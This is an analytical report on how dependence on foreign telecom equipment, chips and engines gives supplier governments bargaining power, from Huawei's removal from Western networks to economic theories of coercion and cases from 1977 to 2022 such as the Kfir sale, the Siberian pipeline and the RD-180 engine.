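Huawei of China is the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with around 30 percent of sales. Its customers have alternatives, mainly Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, but operators that had already filled their networks with Huawei equipment could not switch quickly or cheaply. They therefore depended on Huawei more than its market share alone would suggest.

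#### State support

Critics often attribute Huawei's low prices to state money. In December 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated that the company had received as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, $25 billion was tax breaks, and the rest was grants and cheap land. Huawei disputed the estimate and said government research grants had amounted to less than 0.3 percent of its revenue over ten years.

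These figures measure different things, and both could be accurate. Huawei's percentage leaves out loans and tax relief. The newspaper's $75 billion total counts credit at its full value, although most lenders expect to be repaid, so it does not estimate how much the state lowered Huawei's costs. If Huawei and its customers had borrowed the whole $46 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy would have been about $0.9 billion a year. That is still a large sum, and cheap credit for customers can win orders even when the equipment is no cheaper.

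#### Removal in the United States and Britain

In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, Congress told the FCC to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment that posed a security risk. The programme mostly serves small carriers, with two million customers or fewer, that had bought from Huawei or its Chinese competitor ZTE. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers could at first recover only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which it later repaid by auctioning radio frequencies.

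Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications. The FCC had given 26 companies up to six more months, half because of supply problems and seven because of permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). One operator had to move a migratory bird's nest off a pole, and another needed a barge and a helicopter to get materials to sites in Alaska.

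Replacements existed, but carriers had trouble paying for them, getting them delivered and installing them. In the FCC's latest survey, 35 percent of carriers reported trouble obtaining replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Part of that rise may come from a change in which carriers responded, since carriers stop reporting once they finish, leaving the slowest ones in the survey.

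Britain set a longer deadline. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the core of its 5G networks, the part that manages traffic and customer data, and capped the company at 35 percent of the equipment connecting phones to the network. In July it banned new purchases after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). BT and Vodafone had warned that removal would take at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

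Computer Weekly's *UK comms industry counts the cost of Huawei tech ban* reported that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated the two decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because the government refused to publish its modelling, citing commercially sensitive information in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020).

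In 2022 the government made the 2027 deadline legally binding on 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). BT missed an earlier deadline for its core network but said it was still on course for 2027 (ITPro, *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*, 2023). Tarre (2026) reports in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that replacement across the industry has taken longer than expected. There is little public evidence on whether operators will finish in time. The regulator Ofcom said in reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it sends progress reports to the government but holds no findings on compliance.

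#### Withheld supply, spying or sabotage

In the British case, the United States disrupted the supply. In May 2020 it extended its foreign direct product rule to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the rule had increased the risk to UK networks, because Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other chips and the agency did not have enough confidence in the alternatives. Huawei offered to reserve enough equipment to last two British operators five years, the trade site Telecoms.com reported in *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*. The offer could have prevented a shortage, but the NCSC objected on security grounds and treated supply as a separate matter.

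An operator can guard against a supplier's government withholding equipment by storing spare parts and keeping a second supplier. It has some time to act because installed radios keep working, although they eventually need repairs and software updates.

Neither measure does much to prevent spying. An operator with a warehouse full of spare parts could still be using equipment that copies its customers' traffic. Encryption hides what people say, but the network can still record who contacts whom. Keeping a supplier out of the network's core also limits what the supplier can see.

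A supplier could sabotage a network with a software update that shuts down thousands of base stations at once. Operators can reduce that risk by testing updates first, cutting off the supplier's remote access and using two makers in each area, so that some service remains if one maker's equipment fails. Britain's 35 percent cap on Huawei's share made sense as protection against sabotage or lost supply because it limited how much of the network could fail together. It offered much weaker protection against spying on the calls that passed through Huawei's equipment.

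Most of the public evidence for these dangers concerns what Huawei could do. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, which gives Beijing a way to make demands. British inspectors found serious defects in Huawei's software, but the NCSC said in 2019 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. A government may still decide not to wait for proof, because once a hostile update arrives, it is too late to replace the network.

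Removing Huawei deals with all three dangers it poses, but leaves fewer suppliers. If a market goes from three equal suppliers to two, its concentration index (HHI) rises from 3,333 to 5,000. The UK government allowed a slower transition in fibre broadband partly so that operators would not depend on a single supplier.

#### The European Union's rules

European governments have found it hard to agree on a remedy. Since 2020 the EU has had voluntary guidelines on risky 5G suppliers, which its members have applied unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make them compulsory and give operators three years to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*. The proposal would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns and class the suppliers they control as high-risk. Those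 suppliers would have lost access to EU funding and public contracts, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

Several governments doubted that the EU had the power to do this, since its members are responsible for national security. NewsGhana's *Spain Resists EU Power to Bar Chinese Tech Suppliers* reported that Spain wanted each country to decide which suppliers to exclude. Governments also asked for a more flexible deadline that took account of the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The heads of 17 European operators warned that removal could disrupt service and use up money they needed for 5G and 6G. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily,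 covered their statement sympathetically.

China also objected, telling the World Trade Organization in June that the proposal broke trade rules, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). It threatened "necessary measures". In late November EU governments dropped the clause on designating countries, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. They kept the power to ban individual suppliers, but the act was still not law in early December.

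Fear of Chinese retaliation seems to have contributed to the clause being dropped. In comments on the draft, the Netherlands had urged the EU to consider that risk, according to *ΕΕ* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But China could have retaliated without restricting telecom equipment, for example by restricting metals or European companies' sales in China. Some governments also had legal objections, so they might have dropped the clause even without a threat from Beijing.

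## How dependence becomes bargaining power

When a buyer cannot quickly replace a foreign part, the supplier's government can pressure the buyer by threatening to cut off supply. Economists and political scientists have studied such threats since the Second World War but still disagree about how often the buyer gives in.

### Hirschman and Germany's neighbours

Albert Hirschman wrote his book on trade and power in 1941 and 1942, after escaping Nazi-occupied Europe, to explain how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the war. Economists then largely neglected the book's theory, while political scientists built a field on it, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*.

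Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a state powerful. The supply effect comes from imports that strengthen the state, such as oil and metals for its army. A state can increase this effect by stockpiling or by buying from partners it trusts, and an article on interest.co.nz attributes today's stockpiling of rare earths to the same motive. The influence effect gives a state power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. This power is greater the more the partner gains from the trade and the harder it would be for the partner to trade with someone else.

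Differences in size make this influence lopsided. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new customers for most of its exports, and Germany would have lost little. The payment system also made it harder for Bulgaria to trade elsewhere. The two countries settled their trade through blocked accounts without using foreign currency (Asenova 2007), so Bulgaria could in effect spend its German earnings only on German goods. Germany also paid eastern European exporters more than the world price, which gave them another reason to keep selling to it.

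Some of this history is disputed. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) used archival records of German foreign-exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 to test whether Germany exploited its smaller partners. Ritschl found that trade policy alone had only a small effect and that large-scale exploitation generally began with military occupation. Ritschl also traced part of south-eastern Europe's dependence on Germany to the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union.

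These findings count against the idea that Germany extracted much money through trade. They are weaker evidence about political influence, which may have cost Germany money. Hirschman did not think anyone had to plan the dependence. By his index, Germany's trade already leaned towards small countries more than Britain's or France's did in 1925, eight years before Hitler took power.

### Hubs

Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman studied networks, such as those that carry payments and internet traffic. In many networks a few points, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Newcomers tend to join the hub that already reaches most other members, and each one makes that hub more attractive to the next.

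A main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. A bank that wanted to leave would have to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too.

A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Export licensing gives officials a little of this second power, because applicants have to say who will use the goods and for what. For example, a ministry that licenses magnet exports can learn which foreign factories need the magnets most.

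The state must have physical or legal control of the hub, and its laws and institutions must let it use that control. The United States could monitor payment messages on SWIFT and cut banks off from it, but only with its allies' help, because SWIFT is based in Belgium. On the internet, it could oblige American companies to hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to shut other states out. European governments had less data to monitor because EU privacy law limits what companies may keep.

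Farrell and Newman's theory fits some products better than others. They set aside commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. A magnet factory is not quite a hub, because its customers do not need it to reach one another. It may still be a chokepoint, but one large buyer can pay for an alternative without waiting for other buyers to switch. Nvidia's CUDA software is closer to a hub, since programmers use it partly because other programmers do.

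### What a target will give up

Clayton and colleagues describe a threat as a choice between two outcomes. The target gives in only if

value of complying ≥ value of refusing

If the target meets the supplier's demand, it keeps its supply but suffers whatever harm the demand causes. If it refuses, it loses the supply and manages as well as it can without it. The supplier's power is the difference between how well off the target is with normal supply and how well off it would be after a cut-off. A demand that would harm the target more than this cannot succeed.

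Suppose a country's electronics industry earns $10 billion a year with foreign chips and would earn $7 billion without them. By threatening to withhold the chips, a supplier can win concessions that cost the country at most $3 billion a year. The country might accept a demand that costs $2 billion a year, but it would refuse one that costs $4 billion, even though losing the chips would do serious damage. Governments also care about things other than money, and may consider giving up territory worse than any trade loss.

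Leverage over a target depends on how it would manage if the talks failed, which economists call its outside option. The *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) notes that war is a bargaining problem of the same kind. The timing of a threat can make the outside option much worse. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were attacking it, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal.

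Firms can be easier targets than governments because a firm counts only its own losses. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it also threatened foreign companies that did business there, and European governments protested. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2023) explain in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that foreign banks tend to comply with such sanctions because their American business is worth more to them than their business with the sanctioned country. They also show that a state gains power by combining threats. If a company that breaks one rule stands to lose both its access to dollars and its supply of chips, it will accept a larger demand than it would under either threat alone.

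*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) argues that a supplier can use a buyer's dependence to get a better price, but that dependence alone does not give the supplier political influence. For that, both sides must do better by trading economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over the economic benefits alone.

A factory loses $5,000, after saving the purchase price, for every $100 valve it cannot get. If the seller already charges $5,000, the factory loses only $100, so a threat to stop selling is nearly worthless. The seller's government could restore its leverage by having the price cut, but that would make sense only if it valued the concession it sought more than the lost revenue.

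The objection is weaker where private firms compete, because competition leaves buyers with gains that no government has yet bargained over. The objection also suggests a political use for subsidies, since a low price gives the buyer more to lose. In the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant state may subsidise its exporters so that foreigners come to rely on them. This is a possible motive for export subsidies, but the model does not show that any particular government had it.

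### Why the last few percent matter

The same model shows how the damage from a cut-off grows with the supplier's market share. Imagine a buyer who combines similar inputs from several suppliers. Economists summarise what these inputs cost in a price index:

P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Here p₁ is the first supplier's price, a₁ reflects how useful the buyer finds its product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which must be above 1 for the formula to work. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its term divided by the sum of all the terms. If a government removes suppliers with a combined share w, the sum therefore shrinks to (1 − w) times its old size, and the price index rises by a factor of

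(1 − w)^(−1/(σ − 1))

This price is the cost of assembling an equally useful bundle from the remaining suppliers, not a price that any seller charges. If σ is 3, the factor is 1/√(1 − w), which is 1.41 for a 50 percent share, 3.16 for 90 percent and 4.47 for 95 percent.

The result depends heavily on σ. Clayton and colleagues set it at 6 for foreign goods and non-financial services combined, and at 1.78 for financial services, which buyers find much harder to replace.

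| Share of spending removed | Factor if σ = 6 | Factor if σ = 3 | Factor if σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 2.24 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 3.16 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 4.47 | 46.6 |

Losing even 95 percent of supply less than doubles the cost when substitutes are good. When substitutes are poor, a fall in the dominant supplier's share from 90 to 80 percent more than halves the factor by which losing that supplier would multiply the cost. A new supplier that takes those 10 points does not gain the power that the leader loses, because a buyer with two sources is less exposed to both. Clayton and colleagues see the same logic in "China + 1", the practice of keeping at least one supplier outside China.

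The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at their old prices. That is reasonable if one small country loses its supply, but if the whole world loses a dominant supplier, the others would have to expand many times over, and their prices would rise sharply.

The calculation also describes the medium run, after firms have rearranged production. In the first weeks the elasticity may be close to zero, so a factory may stop. Later, even a poor substitute can limit the damage, because a cheap part adds little to a product's cost even at several times its old price. A threat to withhold a cheap part is therefore strongest at the start, and the target may benefit from stalling.

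Clayton and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula to 2019 data. They found that finance was an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power came from goods. But their main estimate groups all goods and non-financial services together, so it cannot isolate a product such as rare earths, where China's share is far higher. A state could therefore score low on this measure even if it controls a chokepoint.

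### Does dependence predict concessions?

In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measure how unequally two countries depend on each other and test whether this affects relations between their governments. To calculate country A's dependence on country B, they take A's imports from B in each sector as a share of A's total imports, divide each share by the sector's trade elasticity (the elasticity of substitution minus 1), and add up the results. B's power over A is A's dependence on B minus B's dependence on A.

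Suppose chips from B make up 20 percent of A's imports and have a trade elasticity of 2, while clothing from A makes up 12 percent of B's imports and has a trade elasticity of 6. A's dependence on B is 0.20 / 2 = 0.10, and B's dependence on A is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02. B's power over A is the difference, 0.08, most of which arises because chips are harder to replace than clothing.

Liu and Yang calculated the power gap between pairs of countries around the world from 2001 to 2021. They compared it with 6.7 million events that software had extracted from news reports, including ministerial talks, appeals for economic cooperation and offers to accept mediation. Their main analysis left out violent and military events. When the power gap between two countries grew by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of a change), their diplomatic contact rose by an average of 38.4 percent the following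 year.

The result held when the researchers accounted for total trade and differences in the size of the two economies. It also held when they checked whether politics might be driving the trade, by predicting each exporter's power from what its partner had bought before 2000 and from the exporter's later sales to the rest of the world. The effect was larger in sectors with low trade elasticities, as the theory predicts.

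But more contact does not necessarily mean more concessions, since two governments may meet often because one of them keeps refusing. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they cannot assess the outcomes because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks. Maggiori (2026), one of the economists behind the withdrawal formula, still lists whether such power is effective among the field's fundamental questions.

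Research on sanctions gives some reason to doubt that dependence makes governments give way. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an influential study had counted as successes, and accepted only five of them. Other researchers thought his standard was too strict. Such counts also tend to miss threats that worked before anyone imposed a sanction, so they probably understate how often pressure succeeds. Dependence seems to make governments more willing to talk, but there is much less evidence that it makes them concede.

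### What makes a threat credible

One reason dependence may not lead to concessions is that the target doubts the threat, or doubts that giving in would end it.

The supplier's government first needs legal power over the firm, which American and Chinese law grant in fairly similar ways. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and China's Export Control Law of 2020 both let officials require licences for listed goods, whoever owns the exporter. The Chinese law also expressly allows countermeasures against states that abuse export controls to harm China. American companies can lobby Congress and complain publicly more freely than Chinese ones, but the 2018 act exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review.

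Ownership matters more when a government acts informally than when it imposes a formal ban. If the government appoints a company's managers, it can tell them to delay shipments without publishing an order, and later deny it. It can also make the company accept losses that private shareholders would resist. With a private firm, officials who don't impose a formal ban have to rely on other pressure, such as the prospect of losing public contracts. Private ownership gives foreign customers little protection against a formal ban, though, because a firm that ships without a licence risks prosecution.

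Sometimes the supplier is outside the country making the threat. The chipmaking machines that China most wants come from ASML in the Netherlands, so Washington needs Dutch cooperation or a rule that covers foreign-made goods. Allies strengthen a threat by removing alternative suppliers, but each ally also has to accept the cost.

How much an exporting country loses from an export ban depends on its profits. In Liu and Yang's basic model, it loses nothing because its workers can make something else. If it has made investments that it cannot undo, its loss is still small compared with the buyer's. Both results assume competitive producers, and Liu and Yang note that the results may not hold where producers have market power. This is a serious limitation because a firm at a chokepoint is likely to have such power.

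Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, while a kilogram of refined metal costs $95 to make and sells for $100. Each lost sale costs the chip company $20,000 in profit and the refinery $5. If a ban on either product would harm buyers equally, the refinery's government could keep its ban in place much longer.

The chip company may also lose its best customers for good, because the largest buyers have the most money and skill to develop a substitute. Their orders will then pay for a rival's research. A government might still carry out a threat at a loss. Clayton and colleagues point out that a state with many targets has a reputation to protect, because if it backs down once, others may expect it to do so again.

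The target also has to know what it must do to avoid the ban, and the sender must be able to see whether it has done so. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened 25 percent tariffs on Colombian goods unless Colombia let US military planes land with deported migrants. This was a threat to tax imports, not to ban exports, but the demand was clear and anyone could see whether the planes had landed. A demand that a country stop helping an enemy is much harder to check. Some export controls come with no demand. If a government wants to keep a technology away from a rival's army permanently, the rival has nothing to gain by making a concession.

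Finally, the target has to believe that supplies will resume if it gives in, and that the same threat will not return a month later. The sender cannot easily promise this, because it will still have the power that made the threat work. China, for example, extended the pause in its rules on foreign-made goods only until January 2027. A short pause keeps up the pressure, but it also gives every buyer a reason to look for another source.

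Clayton and colleagues argue that repeated threats of punishment are partly self-defeating, because a target that refuses and accepts the loss also escapes future demands. Offers of aid or technology do not have this drawback, though they cost the sender money.

Buyers may also leave before anyone threatens them. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, each country expects a dominant state to exploit its dependence, so it cuts itself off completely. The dominant state would have more power if it bound itself to rules that limited coercion, because others would then keep buying. Few governments go as far as cutting themselves off, since they would lose all the benefits of trade. But Liu and Yang found a milder version of this behaviour, in which countries tended to import less from a partner after a close election there worsened relations between them.

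Hirschman came to doubt that the influence effect was as strong as his book had implied. In a 1978 essay he argued that a small, dependent country pays more attention to the relationship than its larger partner does, and so may work harder to escape it. Withholding support can also drive a country towards a rival. When the United States withdrew its funding for Egypt's Aswan dam in 1956, President Nasser moved closer to the Soviet Union.

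## Foreign engines and chips in weapons and rockets, 1977 to 2022

The theory of leverage is easier to judge from disputes that have ended. In four disputes between 1977 and 2022, one side depended on a foreign engine or chip. The United States was the supplier in two and the buyer in the other two.

### Moran's threshold

In 1990 Theodore Moran of Georgetown University proposed a rule for deciding when the Pentagon should worry about foreign parts. He argued that buying abroad is fairly safe when many suppliers compete, because they would all have to agree to withhold the product, but dangerous when a few control the supply. Under his "4/4/50" rule, the Pentagon should monitor any market in which four or fewer foreign companies or countries provide more than half of the supply. *Industrial Base* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the rule and notes that Moran thought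 it could also be expressed as a concentration index (HHI).

Very different markets can meet Moran's threshold. If four foreign companies each have just over 12.5 percent of a market and many tiny firms share the rest, the HHI is about 625. If one foreign company has just over half, the HHI is at least 2,500. Competition authorities would call the first market unconcentrated and the second highly concentrated.

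Moran (2009) later narrowed the test in *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, arguing that a supplier can credibly withhold a product only if the industry is tightly concentrated, close substitutes are few and switching costs are high. Armies cannot do without steel, but it fails this test because the four largest exporting countries had no more than 40 percent of world steel trade.

Moran's rule does not consider whether the foreign suppliers are in allied or hostile countries, and it does not first exclude products that the armed forces could do without. Two experts told GAO that military requirements are so specific that almost every market has very few possible suppliers, so the rule would exclude little. Bobrow and Kudrle (1994), in *Economic Interdependence and Security*, cite a 1990 count of American suppliers for 18 military products, which found more than two suppliers for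 only three of the products. This scarcity supports Moran's view that many foreign suppliers are safer than a few domestic ones.

### The American engine in Israel's Kfir

Israel developed the Kfir fighter after France stopped selling it combat aircraft in 1967. The airframe followed a French design, but the engine was General Electric's J79, so Israel now depended on the United States instead of France. In late 1976, Israel agreed to sell 24 Kfirs to Ecuador for between $150 million and $200 million. The contract was conditional on US approval, according to an Israeli statement in *State Dept cable 1977-51907* (1977). President Ford's outgoing administration left the decision to President Carter's, which refused approval.

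The Carter administration refused to let Israel sell Kfir aircraft to Ecuador because it wanted to keep advanced weapons out of Latin America. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate subcommittee that Washington would block the sale even if the Soviet Union or France supplied Ecuador instead, the Jewish news agency JTA reported in *U.S. Will Not Permit Israel to Sell Kfirs to Ecuador*. An Israeli statement said the refusal endangered the ability of Israel's aircraft industry to keep making Kfirs at a reasonable cost.

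Israel gave up the sale anyway. It already had J79 engines in its own Kfirs, so it could perhaps have defied Washington once, but it would have needed more engines and spare parts later. The United States had refused to license Israel to make parts for the engine, according to JTA's *U.S. Arms Manufacturers Seen in Campaign to Block Sale of Israeli-made Weaponry*, and a different engine would have meant redesigning and retesting the aircraft. The engine gave Washington the legal right to refuse the sale, but Israel also had reason to comply because it relied on American aid and was asking for F-16 fighters and cluster bombs.

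In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, Israel risked its whole fighter fleet if it refused, and at most one contract if it complied. The case supports the premises that a foreign part can be hard to replace and that a threat to withhold it can win a concession. It also shows that such a concession may achieve little. Israel lost the money, and advanced jets still reached Latin America because Ecuador soon bought Mirage F1 fighters from France.

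The US veto over Kfir sales lasted for decades. Around 1980, the United States let Israel show the aircraft to Mexico but still required its permission for any sale, according to JTA's *U.S. Will Not Object to Israel Making a Sales Presentation to Mexico*. Ecuador finally bought 12 Kfirs in 1981. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that in the mid-1990s the United States approved a second sale to Ecuador, then held it up with new questions after Peru objected, although four of the aircraft were ready for delivery.

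### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. Turbines at 41 compressor stations would push the gas along. European companies had contracts to build these turbines to General Electric designs, and most of the companies bought the rotors, the turbines' spinning cores, from General Electric.

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors to the European turbine makers, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The company lost a $175 million contract, Multinational Monitor (1982) reported. The magazine also quoted a spokesperson for Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, who said the Soviets could buy from Komatsu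 of Japan instead. The Soviets and Komatsu were already discussing an order for 150 pipelaying machines.

In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. This was an early attempt at the reach that the foreign direct product rule now has. The extended ban covered turbines that Europeans had already agreed to deliver, including some with rotors that General Electric had shipped before the first ban.

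The rotors were hard to replace, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique, alone among the European licensees, had the equipment to make them. Its licence barred it from selling them to third countries. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the Soviets would most likely get 40 rotors from Alsthom under an existing contract. Failing that, they might get Western help in making rotors for a Soviet turbine of the same size. The agency expected serious difficulty only if they had to rely mainly on their own resources. The largest Soviet turbines then in operation had half the capacity of General Electric's model, according to *Soviets Said to Dash West's Hope for Massive Deal*, a press report in the CIA's files.

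European governments wanted the gas and the orders. France, Britain, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. In August the French freighter Borodine left Le Havre with three compressors, and the United States banned exports of American goods and technology to the two French companies responsible, according to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*. Two weeks later a Soviet ship left Glasgow with six turbines made by the British company John Brown, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982).

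The US government had power over these companies. John Brown had American subsidiaries, and US officials feared that the harshest penalty available would destroy it. They did not want to destroy a British company, so they chose a milder penalty. Firms often give in to threats that their governments would resist, but here the governments made the decision for them.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in mid-November 1982, according to a news report cited in *Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2017). He said the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic trade, but France denied agreeing to this. Gas from the pipeline reached western Europe in 1984. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, blames the sanctions' failure partly on Washington's unwillingness to bear the costs itself. Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, so American farmers could sell to Moscow while he asked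 European manufacturers to stop selling to it.

The Soviet Union was dangerously dependent by Moran's rule, since two companies controlled the supply of the rotors. It escaped the danger because one of them was in a country whose government wanted the sale to go ahead. The case weakens the premise that a supplier's government can make firms withhold the part, at least when the firms are abroad and their own governments object. It also shows that the number of countries can matter more than the number of companies, though even the number of countries is of little use without knowing what each government wants.

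### Japanese chips in American weapons

In the 1980s Americans worried that they were becoming dependent on foreign chips. American companies' share of world chip sales fell from 64 percent in 1975 to 36 percent in 1991, while Japanese companies' share rose from 19 to 50 percent, according to Bobrow and Kudrle. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, reported on the armed forces' dependence on foreign chips and warned that American leadership was eroding quickly and that the country would become highly dependent unless it acted at once. The task force proposed that the Pentagon spend about $200 million a year for five years on an institute for chip manufacturing, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

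Two years later the politician Shintaro Ishihara made the warning sound like a threat by claiming that Japan could upset the military balance if it sold chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. The claim appeared in *The Japan That Can Say No*, a book he wrote with Akio Morita, the co-founder of Sony. Ishihara was a prominent member of the ruling party, but the government had made no such threat. Japan relied on American forces for its defence and on American customers for much of its export income, so switching its chip sales to the Soviet Union would have severely damaged its own security and economy.

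Some components came almost entirely from abroad. Foreign plants made 98 to 100 percent of the ceramic bases that hold the chips in the F-16 fighter's radars. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which examined missiles, radars, engines and displays for the Pentagon, attributed such dependence partly to mature technologies moving to countries where producers had lower costs and larger scale.

In the one documented case of Japanese government interference, the trade ministry, under pressure from Socialist members of parliament, made Kyocera's American subsidiary withhold advanced ceramic technology from the Tomahawk cruise missile programme, according to Moran. American chipmakers also complained that Japanese firms were holding back their best manufacturing equipment, but in 1991 congressional auditors found no convincing evidence of this. During the Gulf War, American companies asked the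 Commerce Department to help speed up 91 deliveries for the armed forces. Only five involved foreign suppliers, and the auditors found no sign that any foreign company or government had refused to cooperate.

The United States responded by funding its chip industry and limiting foreign takeovers. In 1987 American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the government. The same year Fujitsu dropped its bid for the chipmaker Fairchild after members of Reagan's cabinet objected, although Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled company. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

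Nikon's attempt in 1989 to buy the lithography business of the American company Perkin-Elmer came closer to what Moran feared. Lithography machines print circuits on chips. Moran notes that Nikon already had about half of the world market for them and Canon another fifth, so the purchase would have left American chipmakers with very few other suppliers. The business went instead to an American buyer, Silicon Valley Group, but that company later struggled and became part of the Dutch company ASML in 2001.

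American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993, and South Korean firms took much of the memory-chip market from Japan. Economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. The episode gives little support to the premise that dependence leads to concessions, because Japan never seriously tried to extract any. It fits better with the distinction between depending on a supplier and being vulnerable to it. *An "Adequate Insurance" Approach to Critical Dependencies of the Department of Defense* (Zycher, Solomon and Yager, 1991) draws that distinction, uses memory chips as one example, and finds that depending on domestic suppliers can sometimes be more dangerous than depending on foreign ones.

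### The Russian engine in the Atlas V

The Atlas V rocket carried many American military satellites into orbit on a Russian engine, the RD-180. Lockheed Martin chose the engine in the 1990s because it was powerful, efficient and cheap. American officials also hoped that such orders would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile states. A plan to make the engine in the United States was never carried out, and the Atlas V's operator, United Launch Alliance (ULA), relied on a stockpile of Russian-made engines instead.

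In August 2013, Russian state television reported that Moscow was considering banning exports of the engine, according to U.S. News & World Report's *A Space Race, But On Russia’s Terms* (2013). The following March, Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States imposed sanctions. On 13 May 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry, said Russia would stop delivering and servicing the engines unless it received guarantees that they would launch only civilian payloads.

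United Launch Alliance said in its *ULA Statement Regarding Reports of Russian Engine Restrictions* (2014) that it had a two-year supply of the Russian engines and a second rocket, the Delta, that used only American ones. But ULA had 38 Atlas missions planned and 16 engines in stock, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Engine Wars*. Each launch used one engine, so ULA was 22 short. Experts told the Senate that a cut-off could delay important military satellites by up to four years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What would happen if Russia stopped selling rocket engines to the US?*

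Even so, Washington had little reason to accept Rogozin's demand that it launch only civilian payloads on the Atlas V. Accepting would have ended the rocket's military launches at once, while refusing allowed them to continue until the stock of engines ran out. The only benefit of accepting would have been civilian launches after that point.

Russia also had a reason not to carry out the threat. *Russia Does About-Face on Engine Sales*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Rogozin later said sales would continue because the profits paid for modernising Russian factories. Washington never gave the guarantee, and the Atlas V kept launching military satellites.

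The threat persuaded Congress to end the dependence, but doing so took far longer than two years. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2016, one speaker welcomed the Pentagon's plan to spend over $250 million on a prototype engine but complained that it had come two years after Russia invaded Crimea. The Air Force still said it could not develop a new engine by 2019, and the speaker pointed out that NASA had developed the entire Saturn V moon rocket in less time. Part of the difficulty was matching the record of the RD-180, which had succeeded on 68 launches in a row. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads* (2016) estimated that no successor would equal that until well after 2030. ULA built a new rocket, the Vulcan, around engines from the American company Blue Origin. The Vulcan first flew in January 2024, almost ten years after Rogozin's threat.

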